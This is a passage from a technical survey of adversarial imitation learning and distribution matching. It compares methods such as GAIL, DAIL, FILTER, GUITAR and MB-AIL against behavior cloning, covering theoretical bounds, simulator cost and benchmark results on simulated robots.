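On Space Invaders, DAIL's distance from the expert was 20% smaller than GAIL's, and its normalized score was 12.5% higher. Chirra and colleagues then tested DAIL on two other simplified Atari games and five simulated robots, with 10 thinned demonstrations per task and 16 training runs per result. It clearly outperformed GAIL, AIRL and FAIRL on the games. On the robots, it had the best mean score, but its median was slightly below AIRL's.

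The improvement seems to come from how DAIL's formula treats poor behavior. In these experiments, values of $\ell$ near −2 were typical of almost random play. GAIL gives such a step a reward of 0.127, 18% of its reward when learner and expert match. DAIL gives 0.002, less than 1% of its reward at a match, but still distinguishes between values from −1 to 0, where many of the learner's steps fall. DAIL's rewards also stay between 0 and 1, but that alone does not explain the result. Chirra and colleagues tried each of the formula's two factors separately, scaled to the same range, and both did worse, with the plain $\sigma(\ell)$ doing worst.

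The advantage depends on how the discriminator is trained. On the three games, Chirra and colleagues compared average scores under five settings, where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert:

| Discriminator training | DAIL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalization | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |

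A second search on Space Invaders found formulas of nearly the same shape, and a search on Breakout had DAIL among its top five, so the shape is probably not an accident of one search. But DAIL does not correspond to any f-divergence, so it lacks even the theoretical guarantee that GAIL has under ideal conditions. Its reward is also never negative. The tests do not show how DAIL performs when the expert finishes a task quickly and stops, because the robot runs had a fixed length and players in the games usually score more by staying alive.

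## How much simulator time does this take, and can it be cut?

GAIL came close to the expert on most of its original robot tasks with only a few thinned recordings, but most of those tasks took 25 million simulated steps. Every time the learned reward changes, the learner faces a new reinforcement learning problem. Sometimes that problem can be solved quickly, as when a route planner finds the best route on a road map for a given set of reward weights. But a learner that has only a simulator must find out by trial which behavior scores highest under the new reward.

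### Searching a tree for one reward

In the worst case, the search takes time exponential in the horizon. Swamy and colleagues proved this in 2023 using a tree in which every action leads to a new state and the expert always takes the leftmost branch. Each candidate reward is 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else. When the second player picks one of these rewards, the learner can find that leaf only by trying different sequences of actions.

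A tree with $|A|$ actions and $H$ steps has $|A|^H$ leaves, and the learner needs at least on the order of that many simulated steps to get even half of the expert's reward. With two actions, a 20-step tree has about a million paths and a 50-step tree has about a quadrillion. Planning against the average of all past rewards does not help, because several leaves may then have different rewards and the learner still has to find the best one.

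The search is also unnecessary, since a single demonstration shows the path to the expert's leaf, and behavior cloning would solve the problem from that alone. Swamy and colleagues point out that inverse reinforcement learning has turned imitation, a fairly easy problem, into a series of harder ones.

### Starting from the expert's states

Their remedy is to start simulated runs from states in the demonstrations, much as a list of waypoints helps someone through a maze. Their algorithm MMDP (moment matching by dynamic programming) trains a separate policy for each step, beginning with the last. For step $h$, it works as follows:

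1. Set the simulator to a state that the expert visited at step $h$.
2. Take a random action.
3. Follow the policies already trained for the later steps until the run ends.
4. After many such runs, choose the policy for step $h$ that comes closest to the expert's action under the worst candidate reward, assuming that the later policies finish the run.

In the tree, the learner starts at the expert's last fork, tries both branches and sees that only the left one leads to the expert's leaf. It then moves back one fork and repeats the test. With 20 forks, this takes 40 short runs instead of up to a million full ones.

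In general, MMDP needs on the order of $H^4|A|^2/\varepsilon^2$ simulated steps, times the logarithm of the number of candidate policies and rewards. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed in step 4, as a fraction of the horizon. Doubling the horizon multiplies $H^4$ by 16, but squares the number of paths in the tree.

MMDP has an advantage over cloning because it simulates what its later policies will do. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a track of three rows, where the learner earns a reward for every step in the top two and the expert always stays in the middle. Suppose the policy for step 2 wrongly moves down 10% of the time, and all later policies go straight. Cloning would go straight at step 1, like the expert, and over 100 steps the learner would lose an average of about 10 steps' worth of reward per run. MMDP's simulated runs include step 2's wrong move, so it moves up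 at step 1. That move down then takes the learner only to the middle row, and it loses no reward. This works only if the candidate rewards treat the top two rows alike. If one of them rewarded only the middle row, moving up would count as a mistake.

Training a separate policy for each step is impractical for long runs, so NRMM (no-regret moment matching) trains a single policy. It picks a random step of a demonstration, starts the simulator there, takes a random action and follows the current policy to the end. It then improves the policy using the runs from all rounds so far. The discriminator still compares whole runs from the normal starting point, because comparing only the later parts of runs gives noisier estimates. If each step's reward varies independently, using whole runs makes the variance over 100 steps about 50 times smaller.

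Both algorithms also work when the learner trains a policy afresh for each new reward. The expert may do badly under a temporary learned reward, so training near the expert's states may miss the best policy for it, but the learner doesn't need the best policy. If it does as well as the expert under each reward in turn, and the second player chooses those rewards well, it ends up doing about as well as the expert under all of them. Swamy and colleagues first thought the algorithms would not work in this case, and said so in an early draft.

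### What the head start costs

The saving in simulator time brings back the quadratic error. If the average training error is $\bar\varepsilon$, the imitation gap of MMDP and NRMM can be as large as $\bar\varepsilon H^2$, and the CLIFF problem shows that this bound is tight. In CLIFF, the learner steps off the edge at the start of one in ten 100-step runs. If training runs start at random points in the demonstrations, only one in a hundred starts at the edge, so the measured error is a hundred times smaller than if every run started there.

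FILTER, the practical version, starts at an expert state with probability $\alpha$ and at the normal starting point otherwise. Its gap is at most the smaller of $\bar\varepsilon H^2$ and $\bar\varepsilon_0 H$, where $\bar\varepsilon_0$ is the error measured from the normal start. Swamy and colleagues could not prove much more, because doing well on a mixture of starts does not guarantee doing well on either kind of start.

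The researchers tested FILTER on three simulated walking and running robots and two large mazes that a four-legged robot has to cross. With 25 demonstrations, cloning would have matched the experts on the walking and running tasks, so they made these harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. FILTER found good policies much faster than a strengthened version of GAIL on four of the five tasks. For walking and running, starting half the training runs from expert states worked best, perhaps because the robot has to accelerate before it can match the expert's gait. In the mazes, where exploration is hardest, the best results came from starting every run from an expert state.

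This requires a simulator that the program can set to any state. Most simulators allow it, but a real robot can't be placed in mid-stride at the right speed. The demonstrations also have to record the full state, including velocities, which a video does not provide.

### When the learner cannot do what the expert does

The analysis of MMDP and NRMM assumes that the expert's policy is among those the learner can choose. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when it isn't. For example, a human driver sees things that a car's sensors miss, and a humanoid robot's joints don't move quite like a person's. Even two robots of the same model differ as their parts wear.

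Jia and colleagues proved that for any number $C$ up to $2^H$, there are reinforcement learning problems with $C$ candidate policies in which finding a policy within 1/4 of the optimum takes on the order of $C$ queries to the simulator or to the expert. This holds even if the learner sees the true reward. The workshop paper *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors*, by Espinosa Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, concludes that without further assumptions, no efficient inverse reinforcement learning algorithm avoids compounding errors in the worst case.

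The theorem concerns experts outside the learner's set of policies. When the expert is deterministic and inside that set, Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning, which uses no simulator, grows linearly with the horizon.

The obstacle here is computation rather than a shortage of demonstrations. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a method, STILE, whose gap to the expert grows linearly with the horizon even when the expert is not among the candidate policies. But STILE has to compare every pair of candidates. A million policies make about 500 billion pairs, and a neural network can represent far more than a million policies.

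### Reward-agnostic policy completeness

An efficient method can avoid compounding errors if the learner's policies are flexible enough in a particular sense. The definition uses the *advantage* $A_r^\pi(s,a) = Q_r^\pi(s,a) - V_r^\pi(s)$. This is the extra reward, under $r$, from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ throughout. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of candidate rewards and $\Pi$ the set of policies. The *reward-agnostic policy completeness error* is

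$$\varepsilon_\Pi = \max_{\pi \in \Pi,\; r \in \mathcal{R}} \Bigl( \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_E} \bigl[ \max_a A_r^\pi(s,a) \bigr] - \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_E} \bigl[ A_r^\pi(s,\pi') \bigr] \Bigr),$$

where the averages run over all the states in the expert's runs. The first term is the improvement available if the learner could choose the best action in each state separately. The second is the most that a single policy in $\Pi$ can achieve. The condition holds approximately if the difference stays below a constant as the horizon grows.

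Suppose the car's camera cannot distinguish Road from Verge, so the learner has to behave the same way in both places. The expert drives straight on Road and steers on Verge, so its policy is not in $\Pi$. If the candidate rewards depend only on where the car is, the error is still almost zero, because steering on Road does no harm and a learner that always steers does as well as the expert.

The error is larger if the rewards can also depend on actions. Suppose the reward is 1 for driving straight on Road and 0 for everything else, and the learner currently always drives straight. The ideal change would be to steer only on Verge, where the expert spends 0.1% of its steps and steering gains about 47 points. This would gain 0.047 points per step on average, but no policy in $\Pi$ can achieve it without also steering on Road. Over 1,000 steps the figure rises to 0.37. It cannot exceed about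 1, however long the run, because a learner that always steers gets the whole gain on Verge and loses at most 1 point per step on Road. The condition therefore still holds.

The condition can fail even when imitation is easy. Suppose the expert passes a parking area at every step, but neither the expert's policy nor any of the learner's can enter one. If a candidate reward gives points only for being parked, entering a parking area would gain about 50 points on average over a 100-step run. The completeness error is therefore about 50 and grows with the horizon, although the learner can drive exactly as the expert does.

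Espinosa-Dice and colleagues' algorithm, GUITAR, alternates small changes to the reward with a search for a policy that works backward from the last step, like MMDP. With unlimited demonstrations and $n$ reward updates, it guarantees

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le H\varepsilon_\Pi + H^2\varepsilon + H\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{R}|}{n}}.$$

More simulation cannot reduce the first term. The second comes from imperfect policy search, and it becomes linear in the horizon if the learner sets the search accuracy $\varepsilon$ to $1/H$. If the number of simulator steps grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, as it does in MMDP's bound, this takes $H^2$ times as many steps. Avoiding compounding errors therefore requires more simulator time, but the increase is polynomial in $H$.

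### Which states make good starting points?

GUITAR can also start from states in poorer recordings, such as clumsy attempts to operate a robot by remote control. It uses these recordings only for starting points, because a reward learned from them would encourage clumsiness. How much they help depends on the *coverage coefficient*, the largest ratio of how often the expert visits a state to how often that state appears in the poorer recordings.

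Suppose the complexity term in the bound (the logarithm of the number of candidate policies and rewards, adjusted for the chance of failure) is 100. Adding 10,000 poorer steps to 100 recorded expert steps improves the guarantee if the coefficient is below about 1.8. With 10,000 expert steps, the coefficient must be below about 1.03, so poorer data are useful mainly when expert data are scarce.

In experiments, the choice of starting states made a large difference. In the large mazes, starting from the expert's runs of under 500 steps worked about as well as using all the runs, but starting from the longer runs failed. In a smaller, U-shaped maze, the researchers blocked the expert's route so that the learner had to go around the other way. Starting from the expert's states then failed, as did starting normally. GUITAR succeeded when its starting states came from another policy that had solved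 the learner's version of the maze. That is a lot of help, since the researchers had trained this policy with the true reward.

Changing the limb sizes and joint ranges of a simulated humanoid and a walker left the learner unable to take up the expert's positions. Starting from the states of a policy with the learner's body still sped up learning.

When the simulator can't be set to a chosen state, a cloned policy can act for a random number of steps before the learner takes over. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tried this with less than one full expert run per task. It helped where the cloned policy was reasonably good, but not on the humanoid, where the cloned policy performed poorly.

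### Learning the transitions by trial

The learner can use the expert's states to decide where to search, but it must still discover where actions lead. A common approach is *optimism*, in which the learner keeps every transition model consistent with its runs so far and acts on the one that predicts the most reward. The learner does well if that prediction is correct. Otherwise, the run reveals the error and the learner discards the model.

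For example, a learner may know that each action on Verge has only one outcome, but not what it is. With a learned reward for being on Road, it optimistically assumes that any untried action leads back there. If it drives straight first and lands in Ditch, it will steer on its next visit to Verge, and after that it knows which action to take. It reaches Verge in about one run in eleven, so two visits take about 21 runs on average. A learner without optimism might give up on Verge after its first bad experience, or keep repeating the same action.

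*Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions* (2023) describes MB-TAIL, a version of TAIL for unknown transitions that separates exploration from imitation. MB-TAIL first explores without a reward, choosing the actions whose consequences are most uncertain. It stops when its model can predict the total reward of any policy, under any reward, to within a set error. It then imitates the expert using this model in place of the exact transitions, so changing the learned reward requires more computation but no more simulation.

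It also runs a cloned policy in the simulator to estimate how often the expert visits the states in the recordings. The imitation gap is at most twice the error in this estimate, plus twice the model's error, plus the error in choosing the policy. If each of these three errors is 0.2 steps' worth of reward, the gap is at most one step's worth.

OPT-AIL (2024) and MB-AIL explore and imitate at the same time, and both work when there are too many states to list in a table. OPT-AIL estimates $Q$ values, while MB-AIL, by Li and colleagues, learns a model. In each round, MB-AIL runs its current policy once and slightly adjusts the learned reward. It then discards the models that fit the runs so far much worse than the best one does, and picks the policy and remaining model with the highest predicted total reward. After $K$ rounds, it returns one of its $K$ policies, chosen at random.

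### Demonstrations and simulated runs on one scale

Li and colleagues compare these methods in problems where the total reward of a run is at most 1. The imitation gap each method must guarantee is $\varepsilon$, so in a 100-step run, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is about one step's worth of reward. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Demonstrations | Simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
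| MB-TAIL (few states, deterministic expert) | $\sqrt{H}\,\lvert S\rvert/\varepsilon$ | $H\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ |
| OPT-AIL | $\log\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^2 d\log(\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert\lvert\mathcal{Q}\rvert)/\varepsilon^2$ |
| MB-AIL | $\sigma_E^2\log\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ | $\sigma^2 d\log\lvert\mathcal{P}\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Dually Regularized AIL | $1/\varepsilon$, for a different objective | $1/\varepsilon$, for a different objective |

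The sets $\mathcal{Q}$ and $\mathcal{P}$ contain the candidate $Q$ functions and transition models. The number $d$ measures how often the learner can still be wrong about a new state-action pair after seeing others. The papers define it somewhat differently. $\sigma_E^2$ and $\sigma^2$ are the variances of total reward across runs for the expert and for the most variable policy the learner might try, respectively.

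With ten states, two actions, 100 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, MB-TAIL's bound is 10,000 demonstrations, the same number as when the transitions are known exactly, and 200 million simulated runs. Cloning needs about 100,000 demonstrations in the worst case and no simulation. MB-TAIL uses about 2,200 simulated runs for each demonstration it saves over cloning, which may be worthwhile when people have to record the demonstrations by hand. An earlier method, OAL (online apprenticeship learning), had a bound of 100,000 demonstrations and at least 20 billion simulated runs.

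These polynomial bounds do not contradict the result for the tree, because a tree has about $|A|^H$ states, and the bound for MB-TAIL grows with the square of that number. The bounds count only simulated runs, not computation. MB-AIL's analysis assumes that the learner can find the best combination of policy and model in every round, which may take a lot of computation.

### Predictable systems need fewer runs

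MB-AIL's bounds depend on variance because an average is easier to estimate when the individual values are close together. If every run earns the same total, one run is enough to know the average. When the variance is very small, a term that grows only as $1/\varepsilon$ becomes larger than those in the table.

The car's expert spends about 0.1 steps per run on Verge, so on this scale its total reward has a variance of only about 0.00001. If the total varies about as little under the other candidate rewards, reaching $\varepsilon = 0.01$ takes on the order of $100 \log|\mathcal{R}|$ demonstrations, compared with $10{,}000 \log|\mathcal{R}|$ for OPT-AIL.

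The number of simulated runs depends on the learner's policies, which may be less predictable than the expert. For example, a car that always drives straight usually finishes the run on Road but sometimes spends most of it in Ditch, which gives a variance of about 0.03. Even with no variance, the bound still has a separate term of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ from MB-AIL's reward updates, which is 10,000 runs here.

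With a deterministic expert, cloning needs on the order of $\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon$ demonstrations even if the transitions are random, because it only has to copy actions. MB-AIL has to estimate how often the expert visits each state, which depends on the random transitions as well as on the expert. According to Li and colleagues, MB-AIL is preferable when the possible rewards are few or simple, and cloning when the expert's policy is simple and deterministic but the environment is complicated and random.

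The MB-AIL paper also proves a lower bound on simulated runs, of order $\sigma^2 (\log|\mathcal{P}|)^2 e^{-N}/\varepsilon^2$, and concludes that MB-AIL is close to optimal when demonstrations are scarce. This result is narrow because the factor $e^{-N}$ reduces the bound about 22,000-fold with only ten demonstrations. The theorem also requires at least on the order of $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations, which makes the bound negligible unless the variance is tiny.

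### A faster rate for a different goal

Dually Regularized AIL, which Zhou and colleagues published in September 2026, has a bound of order $1/K + 1/N$, even if the expert acts partly at random. The method adds two penalties to the game between policy and reward. One keeps the policy close to a reference policy, such as one from behavior cloning. The other discourages large rewards in the states that the expert and the learner visit, as LS-IQ does. The penalties give each player's problem a bowl shape, the same property that produces Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's fast rate for inverse reinforcement learning.

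The $1/K + 1/N$ rate applies to the game with these penalties, not to the plain imitation gap. A policy can solve the penalized game almost perfectly and still fall short of the expert, for example because the penalty holds it too close to a poor reference policy. The rate therefore does not contradict Foster and colleagues, who proved that imitating a stochastic expert requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations in general. The bound also cannot be converted directly to the table's scale, because rescaling the reward changes the relative weight of the penalties.

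Weakening the penalties can reduce the plain gap, but the required number of simulated runs grows as $1/(\tau\varepsilon)$, where $\tau$ is the weight of the policy penalty. If $\tau$ has to shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$, the number of runs again grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. The number of demonstrations depends on the weight of the reward penalty in the same way. With fixed weights, the bound on simulated runs also grows as $H^5$, so doubling the horizon multiplies it by 32.

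## When does distribution matching beat plain copying in practice?

Simulated runs are worthwhile if they bring the learner closer to the expert than behavior cloning would with the same demonstrations. In tests on simulated robots, this happens most often when runs are long and demonstrations are few, or when the demonstrations have gaps. Freund, Sarafian and Kraus (2023), in *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning*, also say that distribution matching gains most when demonstrations are few or incomplete. But some of the reported advantage comes from how researchers prepared the demonstrations or trained the cloning baseline.

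### Three demonstrations and a longer horizon

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, varied the horizon while keeping the data fixed. They gave each learner three 1,000-step demonstrations on HalfCheetah, Hopper or Walker2d, and changed the discount factor so that the score depended mainly on the first 10, 100 or 1,000 steps. GAIL also had 3 million steps in the simulator. The table shows each method's average score over three training runs, as a percentage of the expert's.

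| Task | Effective horizon | Behavior cloning | GAIL | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 38 | 18 | 76 |
| | 100 | 27 | 49 | 91 |
| | 1,000 | 13 | 81 | 91 |
| Hopper | 10 | 99 | 95 | 100 |
| | 100 | 56 | 95 | 100 |
| | 1,000 | 18 | 98 | 86 |
| Walker2d | 10 | 105 | 99 | 100 |
| | 100 | 71 | 98 | 100 |
| | 1,000 | 32 | 92 | 94 |

Cloning beat GAIL on all three tasks at the shortest horizon, but GAIL was far ahead at the longest. This agrees with the paper's bounds, which grow quadratically with the effective horizon for cloning and linearly for GAIL. DAgger did about as well as GAIL at the longest horizon, but it required about 20,000 extra actions from the expert during training.

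Distribution matching sometimes did worse than cloning. On HalfCheetah at the longest horizon, a neural-network version of Abbeel and Ng's method scored −1,150, compared with 537 for cloning and 4,097 for the expert.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, changed the actual length of the runs. They used an adversarial form of raw matching and a single demonstration of Hopper, and averaged the imitation gap over five training runs:

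| Steps per run | Gap of behavior cloning | Gap of raw matching |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 16 |
| 500 | 571 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 6,241 | −32 |

With ten demonstrations and 1,000 steps, cloning was still 1,397 points behind the expert, and raw matching was 7 points behind.

### How later steps correct earlier ones

Standard theory does not predict such good results from one demonstration. A single demonstration gives a poor estimate of how often the expert visits each state, so the usual bound for raw matching, of order $H\sqrt{|S|/N}$, allows the learner to miss almost all of the expert's reward.

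In the dead-end problems, the learner can match the expert's later states only by taking the expert's action earlier, even in states that the recordings miss. Xu and colleagues prove that one demonstration is enough for this if the expert's action can lead from any good state to any other. A learner that knows the transitions then takes the expert's action at every step except possibly the last.

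Their smallest example has two good states and a dead end. Each run lasts two steps and is equally likely to start in either good state. Both recordings happen to start in the first good state, and at step 2 one is in the first and the other is in the second. Cloning has no data on the second good state at step 1, so it picks an action at random there. A quarter of its runs fail and lose the reward for both steps, so the average loss is 0.5.

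The matching learner can't reproduce the recorded starts, because half of its runs begin in the second good state whatever it does. But the wrong action there would put those runs in the dead end at step 2, and the dead end never appears in the recordings. The learner therefore takes the expert's action, and its gap is zero.

At the last step there are no later states to match, so the learner can still choose wrongly in an unrecorded state. This costs at most one step's reward. For problems of this kind, the gap of raw matching is of order

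$$\min\left\{1, \sqrt{\frac{|S|}{N}}\right\},$$

however long the runs are. In a test problem with 20 states, one demonstration and runs of 1,000 steps, cloning lost 998.9 steps' worth of reward and raw matching lost 0.7. The figure for raw matching was almost the same at 100 and 2,000 steps. Cloning's guarantee becomes the better of the two only with more than about $|S|H^4$ demonstrations, or 20 trillion in this problem.

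Robots that can fall over resemble these problems only loosely, since a robot can recover from many slightly wrong actions. HalfCheetah's runs never end early, yet GAIL beat cloning there too, so falling over can't be the whole explanation, unless the robot can also get stuck in a position where it makes no progress.

### A better cloning baseline

*Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a second paper by the same four researchers that year, makes cloning look much stronger. It reexamines the results of *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019), which introduced ValueDICE. In the 2019 tests, cloning usually failed to match the expert with one demonstration but succeeded with ten. ValueDICE did well with one, even without a simulator. That was puzzling, because without a simulator ValueDICE has exactly the same information as cloning.

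In their reexamination, Li and colleagues traced the difference to overfitting. Cloning did well early in training, then got worse as the network fitted the single recording too closely. When they added *weight decay*, a small penalty on large network weights, cloning performed about as well as ValueDICE and nearly matched the expert from one complete demonstration. ValueDICE already included a penalty on its weights, and it did poorly when they removed that penalty.

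The 2019 baseline also learned how much randomness to add to its actions. Li and colleagues found that learning the randomness and the action in the same hidden layers hurt cloning considerably, so they trained a deterministic policy instead.

These details matter for the Hopper results, where cloning was still far behind the expert with ten demonstrations, even though it had matched the expert with ten in the ValueDICE tests. A poor score for cloning may therefore reflect the training procedure as much as the amount of data. Anyone comparing cloning with GAIL should at least try weight decay or early stopping, since both take much less computation than millions of simulated steps.

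### Recordings with missing steps

Many of the older comparisons, including GAIL's, used recordings with most steps removed, which hurt cloning more than distribution matching. If only every twentieth step of a 1,000-step run remains, cloning loses the expert's action in 95% of the states the expert visited. Distribution matching depends mainly on how often the expert visits each situation, and 50 state-action pairs spread over the run still give a fair estimate of that because neighboring steps are usually similar.

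Thinning can also reverse the ranking of matching methods. With ten thinned demonstrations, ValueDICE failed even with a simulator, while Discriminator-Actor-Critic still worked. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to ValueDICE's lack of a *target network*, a slowly changing copy of the value network that keeps the training targets from shifting as fast as the estimates.

Some real recordings have gaps, for example when a camera stores only one frame per second. But an engineer who has complete recordings can learn little from tests on thinned ones about whether a simulator is worth building.

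### Predictable simulators

If the same action in the same state always has the same result, a cloning learner that starts where a recorded run started can retrace that run to the end. It can go wrong only if no demonstration began in its starting state. When the number of states is small, this reduces cloning's gap from order $|S|H^2/N$ to order $|S|H/N$. With ten states, 100 steps and 1,000 demonstrations, the bound falls from 100 steps' worth of reward, which is the most a learner can lose, to one step's worth.

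The standard robot tasks, which run in the MuJoCo physics simulator, are almost deterministic, and their starting positions vary little. Li and colleagues think this is why one complete demonstration is often enough for cloning, and they recommend tests with random transitions and more varied starts. Swamy and colleagues made a similar change when they tested FILTER, replacing some of the learner's actions with random ones.

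For robots, retracing a run is only approximate, so it also matters whether small copying errors stay small.

### What matters inside an adversarial method

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 learners to find out which design choices affect the result. They used five walking or running robots and three tasks for a five-fingered robot hand (turning a pen, opening a door and hammering a nail). Each learner received 11 demonstrations, thinned to every twentieth step. They chose random values for more than 50 settings, removed the values that clearly did badly and repeated the experiment. For each remaining value they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly what an engineer could expect after trying 13 random combinations of the other settings and keeping the best.

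How the program rescaled the robot's sensor readings often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm. Rescaling helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Algorithms that reuse old simulated runs needed far fewer steps than PPO, which learns almost entirely from recent ones.

Starting from a cloned policy helped surprisingly little. The cloned policy was much better than a random one, but the discriminator and value estimates still started out random, so the first updates quickly made the policy worse. Combining the two approaches may therefore require training the discriminator and value networks before using them to update the policy.

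On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, the learners did very well without any safeguard against an overconfident discriminator. Safeguards mattered on Humanoid, which has more joints to control, and on the hand tasks. Spectral normalization did best overall, but dropout and weight decay, both common in supervised learning, came close. Without a safeguard, the discriminator worked best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, so a comparison that uses one learning rate for every safeguard can give the wrong ranking.

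The study also confirmed that GAIL's positive reward favors long runs. On five tasks where longer runs generally meant better performance, including Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, this reward did much better than the other formulas, but only without the absorbing state. So some of the older adversarial methods' success on these tasks may not have come from imitation.

### Human demonstrations

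Most experts in these tests are networks that researchers trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. For the door and hammer tasks, Orsini and colleagues also had recordings of a person controlling the hand, and some of their conclusions changed:

| Design choice | Network as expert | Person as expert |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward formula | $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | $-\log(1-D)$ |
| Showing actions to the discriminator | Usually helps | Hurts |
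| Safeguards for the discriminator | Less important | More important |

Human demonstrators pause to think, and they may act differently in the same situation. They could also stop when they considered the task finished, and some took more than 200 steps, whereas the learner's runs always lasted exactly 200. The learner may therefore have to make the same movement at a different speed, which requires different actions. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this is why leaving the actions out helped.

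It may also explain why the best reward formula changed. The formula that worked best with networks as experts minimizes the reverse KL divergence, which has no upper limit, while the other minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has one. When an exact match is impossible, a penalty with an upper limit probably lets the learner make better compromises.

Two tasks are too few to settle how well adversarial methods work with human recordings. Some of the hammer recordings also appear to show failed attempts, and the reward used for scoring differed slightly from what the person was trying to do. Still, doing well with human recordings matters most for robots that learn from people, and a method that does well only with recordings from trained networks has not done this.

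### MB-AIL on three robots

The designers of MB-AIL, the method that learns a model of the transitions, tested it in 2025 with 64 demonstrations per task. Li and colleagues (not the group that reexamined ValueDICE) report these average scores over three training runs:

| Task | Expert | Behavior cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
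| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

All three matching methods beat cloning on every task. On Humanoid, MB-AIL reached 99% of the expert's score, while no other method got above 34%. MB-AIL also reached its best performance in fewer simulated steps than OPT-AIL, taking about 60,000 versus 210,000 on Hopper, 120,000 versus 320,000 on Walker2d, and 90,000 versus 220,000 on Humanoid.

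The size of the advantage over cloning is doubtful. In Ho and Ermon's original tests, cloning scored higher on Hopper with 25 thinned demonstrations from a similar expert than it did here with 64. GAIL also matched the expert on Humanoid in those tests, after 75 million simulated steps. GAIL's low score here may be partly due to much shorter training, in which case the result would show that MB-AIL is efficient rather than that GAIL is limited in what it can learn.

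Li and colleagues also varied the network sizes on Walker2d. Cutting the reward network's width from 256 to 128 units lowered the score only from 4,170 to 4,110, while cutting the policy network's width from 1,024 to 256 lowered it to 705. They take this as evidence that rewards are simpler to learn than policies, which would favor methods that learn a reward.

That reading goes too far, because a policy network with only 100 units per layer was enough for GAIL to reach 92% of the expert's score on Walker2d in Xu, Li and Yu's experiments. A network with 256 units can therefore represent a good walking policy, and the drop to 705 probably has more to do with how MB-AIL trains the policy. More direct support comes from small grid worlds, where Li and colleagues found that a smaller set of candidate rewards could improve the learner's performance.

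### Tuning with a reward the learner does not have

In the study by Orsini and colleagues, the learners never saw the true reward, but the researchers used it to choose the best settings. An engineer who uses imitation because nobody can write down the reward cannot choose settings this way. The published scores therefore show what a well-tuned method can do rather than what an engineer would get on the first attempt at a new task.

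One remedy is to tune the method on a similar task with a known reward and then keep the settings. Orsini and colleagues got good results on all their tasks with nearly the same settings. But they still chose the discriminator's learning rate and how to rescale the inputs separately for each task, and rescaling was among the choices that mattered most. Another option is to directly compare the states the learner visits with those the expert visits, as Chirra and colleagues did when they searched for reward formulas.

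Freund and colleagues describe a quick check on a learned reward. They save copies of a cloned policy at different points in its training, run each copy, and plot the learned reward of its runs against the true reward. If better runs do not tend to get higher learned rewards, reinforcement learning will usually fail. Even a perfect ordering does not guarantee success, and the check requires the true reward.

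### Simulated steps are a cost too

Most comparisons give every method the same demonstrations and do not penalize methods for using more simulated steps. In the experiments of Xu, Li and Yu, GAIL used 1,000 simulated steps for every recorded one. A fast simulator can easily produce 3 million steps, but a real robot taking 20 steps per second would need about 42 hours of continuous operation. At the same speed, MB-AIL's 60,000 steps on Hopper would take 50 minutes, not counting the computation for planning with its learned model.

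Recording more demonstrations may take even less effort. At 20 steps per second, a 1,000-step run lasts 50 seconds, so going from three demonstrations to ten takes about six minutes of the expert's time. In the ValueDICE tests, ten were enough for cloning. Distribution matching makes more sense when the expert is no longer available, when each demonstration is expensive or dangerous, or when important states are so rare that a few more recordings would probably miss them too.

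### If the learner cannot represent the expert

Extra demonstrations do not solve misspecification, where the learner cannot represent the expert's policy. Most robot benchmarks avoid this problem because the expert is a network, often no larger than the learner's. A learner much smaller than the expert may need information beyond the demonstrations, however many it has. GUITAR gets this information from a simulator, while OVI (Viano et al., 2026) gets it by querying the expert.

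OVI relies on the fact that an expert's values can be much simpler than its actions. Suppose a taxi driver passes 1,000 junctions where left and right are equally good, and has a fixed habit at each. A learner that copies actions has to find the right set of habits among $2^{1000}$ possibilities. The value function is the same for all of them, because both turns are equally good. Viano and colleagues construct another example in which the expert's actions depend on irrelevant details of what it sees. Any set of policies that covers all the possible experts has to be exponentially large, but the same simple set of value functions works for all of them.

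OVI trains the policy one step of the run at a time, beginning with the first. For step $h$, it works as follows:

1. Run the policies already trained for the earlier steps many times, and ask the expert what it would do in each state reached at step $h$.
2. Start with a policy for step $h$ that picks actions at random.
3. Among the candidate $Q$ functions, find the one under which the expert's answers beat the current policy by the most.
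4. Make actions with a high value under that $Q$ function more likely.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, take the average of the resulting policies, and move on to step $h+1$.

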